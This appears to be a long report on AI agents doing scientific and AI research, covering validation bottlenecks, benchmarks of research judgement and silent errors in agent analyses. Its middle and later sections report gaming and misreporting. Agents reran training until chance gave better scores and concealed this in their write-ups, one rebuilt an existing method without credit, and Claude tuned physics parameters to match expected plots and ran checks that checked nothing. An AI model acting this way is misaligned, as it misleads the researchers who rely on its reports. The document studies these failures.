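Finally, models learned programming from an enormous amount of training text. The scientific literature is also huge, but it leaves out much of what scientists know. Google DeepMind gives the example of getting a cell line to grow, which people learn through years of practice and failure. Papers also rarely describe failed attempts, whereas a software project's history often preserves them. Scientists can write some of their practical knowledge into "skills", text files with instructions for an agent, but only the part they can put into words.

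### Cheap ideas and slow validation

*Conjecture Machines* mainly argues that agents have made ideas abundant and easy to produce, while testing them in the real world remains slow and expensive. This creates a validation bottleneck, which Google DeepMind thinks is getting worse in most disciplines. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities.

More ideas don't help much if a laboratory can't test them. For example, a laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year, one in ten of which is correct, makes two discoveries a year. If an agent increases the supply of hypotheses from 100 to 10,000, the laboratory still tests 20 and makes two discoveries. But if the agent can also rank them so that three in ten of those tested are correct, the laboratory makes six. When the number of tests is limited, an agent's value depends on how well it picks what to test. In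 the liver fibrosis trial, Co-Scientist picked better than an expert, though with only five targets.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind agent, takes a problem expressed as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next generation. It can run unattended because the computer does the scoring. For a chemical catalyst, though, someone still has to make the highest-scoring candidate and measure it. A very thorough search can even be a disadvantage here, because it may find a candidate whose high score comes from an error in the simulation.

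Automated laboratories could increase the number of tests. Robots can work through the night and handle many samples in parallel, which is why Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them. But robots can't make cells grow faster. If a culture takes five days, a laboratory with enough equipment can test 500 separate ideas in those five days. But if each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, ten experiments take 50 days however many robots the laboratory has. Automation therefore helps most when scientists can list the possibilities in advance, as in drug screening, and least when each result changes the question.

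Automated laboratories are also expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. Google DeepMind wants governments to consider central facilities shared by many scientists, and to open existing laboratories to researchers with computational predictions to test. It has an interest in this because its products generate hypotheses that need testing, but it also funds independent scientists to test some ideas from AI agents in the laboratory.

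### Where the precedent fits best

Different kinds of research resemble programming to very different degrees. The table puts the closest first, and the waiting times are only rough.

| Kind of research | What tests a result | Usual wait for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Algorithms and AI experiments | A score that a computer calculates | Minutes to weeks |
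| Simulation and data analysis | A trusted reference, new data or an expert | Minutes to rerun, often months to confirm |
| Automated laboratory work | Measurements by robots | Hours to weeks |
| Manual laboratory work | Measurements by people | Days to months |
| Field and clinical research | Events in nature or patients' health | Months to years |

*Formal mathematics* comes first because it suits agents even better than programming does. A proof checker confirms every step, whereas software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Failed attempts use only computing power, so it made sense to set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. But people still have to absorb the proofs, and Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion".

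Progress on *algorithms and AI experiments* has been almost as fast. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This kind of research ranks below mathematics because a score can leave out something important, as the failed transfer to larger models showed, and because full-sized training runs are expensive.

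*Simulation and data analysis* resemble programming because the daily work is mostly writing code. Agents will probably take over the coding as quickly as they did in software. The difference is that an analysis can run without errors and still be wrong. Mishra-Sharma's agent could compare its cosmology program with CLASS, but someone exploring a new dataset usually has no such reference. About a fifth of the statements in Kosmos's reports were inaccurate, even though its code ran.

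*Automated laboratory work* provides better evidence than another analysis of old data because it tests the question directly by experiment. But it resembles programming less, since each attempt uses up materials and takes longer. The results of *manual laboratory work* also depend on the skill of the person at the bench. An agent such as Biomni can plan the work, but if the experiment fails because of someone's technique, the agent learns very little about its plan.

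*Field and clinical research* comes last because it lacks nearly everything that helped coding agents. An ecologist who forgets a measurement during the breeding season has to wait a year, and the weather will be different. A clinical trial can harm people, and it may take years to find out whether a treatment prevents a disease, however fast an agent works.

But most projects involve more than one of these kinds of work. A clinical researcher may soon stop writing statistical code, as programmers have stopped typing theirs, but may still have to wait three years for the patients' results.

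## Whether agents can choose and judge research as well as people do

In 2026, researchers used several methods to measure how well agents judge what to test, and the results look contradictory. Agents beat experts in some tests, but in others they produced work that experts rejected outright.

Research judgement consists of several abilities, and an agent could be excellent at one and bad at another. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring this judgement in language models, distinguishes problem selection, which requires a sense of which problems matter, from "tactical taste", which covers designing experiments and interpreting the results. A researcher also has to notice when an answer is good enough and when an approach has failed.

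### Open questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that weren't public yet, then had researchers who wrote those papers grade the agents' work. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their findings. The graders had spent months on these questions, so they could judge the answers better than most conference reviewers. Conference review is also very inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

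One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for model use, GPU credit and web access.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data-shift paper got a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses didn't work out.

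Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures. One was *poor judgement about what a publishable result requires*. The agents tested ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data-shift paper, called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

The agents were *uncreative when criticised*. An AI reviewer read their drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

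The agents *didn't backtrack effectively*. The data-shift agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never changed course again, though it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It failed to build the detector and wrote a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't exist.

They also had *little awareness of their resources*, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They showed *instruction drift* too, gradually ceasing to follow their instructions. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

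The biggest problem was probably the early experiments. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. These agents also tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, so they were left with the least interesting ones.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The design required a paper even if an agent had nothing to report. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. But their predictions weren't uniformly pessimistic. Before the test, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most were too pessimistic about the engineering, since they expected the agents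 to get stuck on technical errors.

To check whether the model or the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did clearly better at finding a dataset with a real shift in it, but its experiments were also too small, and it contributed nothing new. It had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

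### Inventing a training method

A vague goal may have been the problem. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gave agents a much clearer goal: beat a strong existing method for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its general training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares their results with SDPO, a method people recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

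On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower and got some of its gain in ways the task didn't allow. After adjusting for both problems, the figure was 15%, which Sol apparently achieved by adapting existing methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2%.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Training involves randomness, so the best of several runs will score above the average even if the method is useless. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods at length without making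 clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to disguise bad results. This may be because InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise and the shadow evaluations did not. A score helps an agent tell whether it is improving, but also gives it something to exploit.

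Epoch AI later tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Agents made the same mistake in the shadow evaluations, but here we know the abandoned idea works. Weakness at inventing methods wasn't the only problem, since even models that had probably seen SDPO couldn't fully reproduce it.

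InnovationEval's main weakness is that it used only one human invention, and a successful one. Researchers try many training methods that fail and never get published. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match SDPO, so the 15% compares agents with a human success, not an average human attempt.

### Everyday work at a research group

Epoch AI also tested agents on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October test of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one unaided attempt at each task. The models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026)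 reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious handicap for an agent that must decide when its work is done.

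Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks. A model's general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it does this kind of work. But the tasks come from a single organisation, whose staff also set the standard and graded the results by hand. Some of the tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with research judgement.

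### Choosing experiments for a fixed goal

Agents do far better when someone else has chosen the problem and written a way to score the answer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgement under these conditions on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. To keep coding ability from affecting the result, they had the model under test, called the Researcher, describe each experiment in words. A second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. The Researcher then chose the next experiment, until it had used 40 hours on one GPU or five days had passed.

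At least two experts tried each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. There were 24 experts in all, and several had recently worked at leading AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task, using the ratio

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}.$$

Here $C(s)$ is the computing time needed to reach $s$, the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 of its 40 hours, $M$ is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, $M$ is 10/40 = 0.25.

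Claude Opus 5.5 had an average $M$ of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. Its attempts cost about $280 each on average, compared with more than $9,000 for an expert's, mostly because the experts' time was expensive. The measure also put the models at a disadvantage, since it compared their typical attempts with the best human one.

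Since December 2025, the best models' $M$ has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months. Agents are getting much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their lead over that result is growing much more slowly.

The transcripts show weaknesses that can't be seen in the average. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, which came second to Opus 5.5, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped testing an idea partway through.

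How well agents choose and judge research seems to depend at least partly on how people set them up. In one setup, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while experiments ran, instead of waiting for the result. It began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the confidence interval included a small decline.

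TasteVal also had quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scoring visible, so the comparison was unfair to the models. Still, the result suggests that part of the agents' advantage comes from having a score.

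Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, which looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, also had a clear score. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. According to Anthropic, the agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and the two people worked for about a week. If each person worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. But agents would have this advantage in practice too, as long as someone can pay for them. The more serious problem is that the agents' method did very well on a task that wasn't quite the one people cared about, and it didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

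Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they gave agents built on Opus 4.8 public benchmarks for ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it in about 30 minutes on one GPU and tried to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Those methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a new method, and an agent can fit many more attempts into a comparable project.

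### Choosing the next step

Most projects also involve many smaller decisions that have no score. Anthropic studied sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the human's or the AI's choice was better.

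Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Every model faced the same decisions, so the increase is good evidence of progress. But the results are poor evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made a mistake. In 127 other moments when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

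If a share $f$ of researchers' decisions in ordinary work are poor, the two percentages imply that Claude's suggestion would be better in roughly $0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$ of cases. That is more than half only if $f$ is above 68%, or about two decisions in three. Claude could be useful as a second opinion at a much lower $f$, if the researcher can recognise which of its suggestions are good. The judge was also a Claude model, which might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

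### Choosing their own experiments

TasteVal and the next-step test both start from a problem that a person has chosen, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents propose their own experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers about language models and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, so the study could check the rankings against real results.

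AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same check first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

The agents were worse at choosing among their ideas than at coming up with them. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them in much the same order.

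The agents' predictions were also about as accurate as those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions, so reading the code and searching the literature didn't measurably help. Kanke measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments passed for the other papers.

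AI models made all the quality judgements, and no people did the task for comparison. Human researchers may also write their favourite idea first and rank it highest. The agents also knew that their ranking had no consequences, because all five experiments would run. An agent that could run only one might have thought harder about the ranking.

Comparing models with human opinion has problems of its own. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and records which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, but only 48% when run at low effort, which is no better than guessing. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.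 Nobody carried out the proposals either, so a model with better judgement than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them.

### Why the tests disagree

The simplest explanation is that agents are good at finding the next experiment for a fixed goal, but bad at choosing the goal, recognising when a result is good enough, and abandoning a failed approach for a better one. This fits most of the evidence.

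| Test | Did the agent have a score to improve? | Human yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | No | Standard of a top conference | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| InnovationEval | Yes | One successful invention | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Epoch AI's own tasks, November | Mostly no | Standard for employees | Below the standard on every task |
| TasteVal | Yes | Best expert attempt on each task | 2.3 times as efficient |
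| Weak-to-strong project | Yes | Two researchers for about a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Next-step decisions | No | Choices that had gone badly | Better 64% of the time |

Several tests used Opus 4.8, so their results can be compared without a change of model. On TasteVal, it was roughly level with the best expert, at 0.84 times the expert's efficiency (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78). Agents built on it beat 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' project, but in the shadow evaluations it produced two papers that experts firmly rejected. The model's age can't explain that difference. Having a separate agent write the code doesn't explain it either, because Opus 4.8 did about as well on TasteVal when it wrote the code itself.

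InnovationEval is an exception, because its agents had a clear score and still failed. The difference seems to be whether combining known methods is enough. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' TasteVal submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined published methods. Agents could therefore beat the experts without inventing anything. SDPO was new when it was published, so agents that hadn't seen it needed to invent something comparable.

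Agents therefore need more than a fixed goal. They do best when they can also test ideas quickly and get a long way with existing methods. Much AI research is like this, so people's share of the work there could keep shrinking even if agents never become inventive. Agents would probably be less useful to a biologist who has no score to measure progress and can run only two experiments a month.

Some of the disagreement also comes from comparing agents with different human standards. In the shadow evaluations, agents had to meet the standard of a major conference, which many human papers don't meet. Chen and colleagues compared agents with people who had one working day. The same agent could easily fail the first test and pass the second.

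Some weaknesses appeared in both the shadow evaluations and TasteVal. The Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations drew big conclusions from tiny experiments, and Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether its TasteVal results were due to chance, even though it did very well overall. TasteVal scored the final solution on data that the Researcher couldn't see, so a lucky result along the way counted for little. The shadow evaluations had no such protection, and a wrong conclusion on the first day could ruin the whole project.

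### How quickly these results go out of date

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They gave groups of agents only a short description of a scope, such as a topic in optimisation theory, and told them to make useful progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but most of the work had not yet been reviewed, and they describe much of it as incremental.

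Their warning applies especially to the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models, and on TasteVal, Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8. The two rejections are therefore old evidence of what agents can't do in December. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

Still, the newer results suggest that the weakness hasn't disappeared. Kanke tested current models in October and found that they mostly proposed obvious next steps. Hong's November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both still relied too much on first attempts. Agents seem to be improving at open-ended work, but nobody has yet measured problem choice consistently across many models, so there is no doubling time for it like the three months TasteVal reports.

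Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a more impressive example from mathematics. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where certain points, called zeros, lie. The employee left every mathematical choice to Claude, which generated more than 600 initial ideas. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous record of about 42%.

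In that project, an agent dropped hundreds of ideas and settled for a smaller but worthwhile goal, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do. But mathematicians had been trying to raise this percentage for years, so the value of the smaller goal was already clear. A proof also shows when the work is finished, whereas an agent studying language-model personas has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

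### The same agents with and without human ideas

If agents have trouble choosing a direction, human direction should help. The clearest test is to run the same agent with and without it, but few studies have done so. An early one tested Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system that linked several agents into a pipeline from literature review to final report and let people comment between stages. Its developers reported that this feedback improved the research. Models were far weaker then, so this is poor evidence of how much help today's agents need.

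In a more recent comparison, Chen and colleagues started some of their agents with ideas from experienced researchers and let others find their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need such guidance.

That conclusion holds at most for problems like theirs. People had already decided which behaviours to fix and chosen the benchmarks, so all the agents worked under a good deal of human direction. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour also loses little by starting with a bad one. And supplying an idea at the beginning is only one kind of steering, which can't replace having a supervisor read the first results and point out that the dataset is too small.

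Fujimura's trial runs suggest that even very brief human input can affect what an agent chooses to study when the goal is open. When the instructions named computer science as the field, one agent drew almost half of its candidate questions from storage, compression and caching, apparently because the instructions limited its storage. Another run with nearly the same instructions had produced many of the same candidates, although neither agent could see the other's work. Fujimura then removed the field and added one sentence suggesting societal problems that could be studied with open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems, and the agent chose to study how drinking water is monitored for PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants.

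These runs weren't a controlled experiment, because Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions too. They also show only that the sentence changed the topic, not that it improved the research. Only AI reviewers judged the five papers from the system's final version, and rated them at or near the level of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference.

The shadow evaluations suggest a way for scientists to steer agents in very little time. The AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the human experts later considered decisive, including the hand-picked data. But they listed them beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A scientist might have rescued a project on its second day just by pointing out which criticism was fatal. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by giving half of the agents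 a few short messages from an expert and having other experts grade all the papers without knowing which agents had received the messages.

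## How wrong parameters and analyses go unnoticed

A scientist can correct an agent's mistake only after noticing it, and some errors give no warning. The most detailed account of such errors comes from Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who spent the last two weeks of December 2025 directing Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. He released the resulting paper in January 2026, and in March Anthropic published his account of how much had gone wrong.

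### A calculation in 102 tasks

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the spray's shape with a number called the C-parameter, which runs from 0 for two thin jets flying apart to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. Experiments have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict the same distribution, but the exact calculation is too hard, so theorists approximate. The standard approximations give nonsensical results at a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there.

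The repair involves adding up an infinite series of terms that become large near the kink. It starts from a factorisation formula, which splits the prediction into parts for the initial hard collision, the jets, and the soft (low-energy) radiation around them. Physicists calculate each part separately and then combine them, so a mistake in this formula makes everything calculated from it wrong.

Schwartz chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an answer he was confident he could work out alone. He first asked the leading models for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then directed Claude in small steps, using only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini. The three models drafted a plan together, and Claude divided it into 102 tasks in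 seven stages, with a separate file for each task's results.

After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. The project went through more than 110 drafts in two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

Some of the early mistakes were easy to catch. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage when it had done only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. It also got factors of 2 wrong when it compared the theory with a simulation, but the mistake was easy to see because the two disagreed. By 22 December, the draft looked professional and the plots matched expectations, but Schwartz had not yet read it carefully.

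### What was wrong with the draft

When Schwartz pressed Claude about a suspicious term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Schwartz investigated further and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the actual errors. Agreement between theory and simulation is normally good evidence that a calculation is right, so someone who looked only at the plots would have been reassured. To doubt the ln 3 term, Schwartz needed some idea of which terms belonged in the answer.

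The uncertainty band was wrong too. Theorists estimate the uncertainty of such a prediction by varying energy scales whose exact values are a matter of choice and seeing how far the result moves. Schwartz had asked Claude to vary the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude decided the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The plot looked as a physicist would hope, but in hindsight Schwartz calls it too good. Asking Claude to double-check hadn't helped, because by then it was no longer finding mistakes.

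The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first because the formula looked natural, and it took him hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive that part from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated the results that depended on it.

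Some of Claude's checks verified nothing. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to known results, Claude kept producing documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. The draft also stated, without deriving it, that soft radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Claude derived the relation from scratch, it found that the change depends on the square of a momentum. Schwartz could find such errors only by reading the checks as closely as the calculation.

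Claude also simplified the code by multiplying an existing approximation by a correction factor. When the factor is 1, the formula reduces to the approximation, so a test of that case would always pass, even though the formula left out the physics that Schwartz wanted. Finding this error took hours of debugging.

Claude didn't know which tests would expose its mistakes, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones, such as checking that a prediction doesn't depend on certain arbitrary choices of energy scale. Each test revealed bugs. A student who didn't know how to do one of these tests might need two weeks for it, while Claude needed a brief instruction and about five minutes. But someone without Schwartz's expertise wouldn't have known which tests to ask for.

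This is one physicist's account of one project, published on the website of the company that makes Claude. But Schwartz is frank about the faults. He could recognise them only because he had picked a problem he already knew how to solve. If nobody had known how to solve it, the wrong factorisation formula might well have ended up in a published paper.

### Reports on newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and there are few similarly detailed accounts of later models in physics. Jacques Distler, a physicist at the University of Texas, tried Claude Opus 4.7 in May and describes the results in *Code* (2026). When asked about an abstract mathematical object, Claude answered that it didn't know and that guessing would only waste Distler's time, a response Distler had never seen from a language model. In the comments, Distler adds that a colleague tried to have Claude calculate a set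 of Feynman diagrams, a routine task for existing software, and that the attempts were "nothing short of hopeless", though a failure like that is at least easy to notice.

Distler also had Claude modernise some web software, and one of Claude's errors was silent. The program needed a fresh copy of a piece of text, but instead of the plain copy command, Claude used one that also converts the text's encoding. This worked for ordinary letters but failed on rarer characters such as 𝔸, which mathematicians use. The software's extensive tests didn't cover this case.

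Newer models have probably improved. GPT-6-Astra did far better than most other agents on Lee and colleagues' integrity check, though some of its papers still failed.

### Wrong defaults and conventions

Claude's choice of copy command was a wrong default, reasonable in most cases but not in this one. Schwartz saw the same problem in a physics project that used a non-standard convention. Claude kept returning to the textbook version, even after writing down the right one. Such errors look normal because the wrong version is the one most other papers use.

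Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, measured how often this happens in a medical analysis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from a study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. In nine runs, the agent wrote its own analysis plan from a short description of three outcomes. In nine more, it received a detailed plan. Wu and colleagues then compared its code and results with those of the original study. (In another nine runs, it only proposed research questions.)

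For the first outcome, how long an eye took to reach good vision, the correct analysis included 5,978 eyes. Seven of the nine runs without a detailed plan included only 5,794, because their code used a strict inequality where it should have included the boundary. If a study admits everyone who scores 70 or less, for example, writing "less than 70" excludes everyone who scored exactly 70. The programs ran without error messages, and the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years whether or not the 184 missing eyes were included. A doctor who compared that figure with the published one would have concluded that the analysis was right.

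The detailed plan fixed this problem in seven of the eight completed runs, but all eight made a different error. They included the number of injections each eye had received in the statistical model, even though the plan required leaving it out and explained why. Wu and colleagues suspect that language models are better at reproducing a visible pattern than at deliberately omitting something.

The effect of this error varied a lot. The original study had found a hazard ratio of 1.434 for initial vision, meaning an eye that started five letters better on the eye chart was about 43% more likely to reach good vision at any given time. Four of the eight runs produced ratios between 1.430 and 1.436, and the other four produced ratios between 1.219 and 1.264. So checking the final number against the original result would have caught the wrong model in only half the runs, and that check requires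 already knowing the right answer.

Five of the runs without a detailed plan reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter instead of giving it per five letters. This is mathematically correct, since $1.075^5 \approx 1.44$, but an eye doctor who assumed the usual five-letter unit would think the effect was about 7.5% instead of 44%.

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) asked an agent built on GPT-4o for the difference in frequency between two carbon signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. The agent multiplied the difference of 51.2 parts per million by 600 MHz and got 30.7 kHz. Its code had no errors, but it used the wrong frequency. A 600 MHz spectrometer is named after the frequency at which hydrogen responds, and carbon responds at about a quarter of that, so the answer should have been 7.7 kHz.

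Doctors already use agents for published work. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the statistical code, made the figures and drafted the text for *Diagnostic Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Computed Tomography in Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis*, an October 2026 study of ovarian cancer. The researchers had agreed the analysis plan, coded the patient data by hand and reviewed all of Claude's outputs. There is no reason to think the results are wrong. But in the eye study, a good plan and a plausible result were not enough to show that the code was right, and someone had to compare the model's formula with the plan line by line.

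### Tuning to the expected answer

When a scientist knows roughly what answer to expect, an agent can produce it without doing the calculation correctly. Claude's adjusted parameters are the clearest example. The output looks better than normal because most people would take a match with the expected answer as a sign of success. Gao and colleagues seem to have had this danger in mind when they told their physics agent not to treat the published values as targets.

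An analysis can also be biased toward the expected answer even when nobody adjusts it to get that answer. The best-known dispute about this involved the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that was not directed by a large language model. In a *Nature* paper in November 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged.

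In 2024, a group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the products and concluded that none of them was new. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed positions. In many of the real samples, different elements probably shared the same positions at random, which would make them known materials. The two kinds of structure can give very similar X-ray diffraction patterns, and the group judged the automated fits too poor to tell them apart. The A-Lab team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could have done better fits.

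The software had checked the samples against the compounds the laboratory was trying to make, so a rough match looked like a success. A specialist had to ask what else would produce the same pattern.

Today's agents have a similar weakness. *Crucible* (2026), a chemistry benchmark from November, classifies the errors in 9,587 failed answers by 14 models. Among errors in analysing results, the most common was giving the right chemical formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms connected or arranged differently. Such an answer looks well supported because the molecule has the right atoms and mass.

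### Silent simplification

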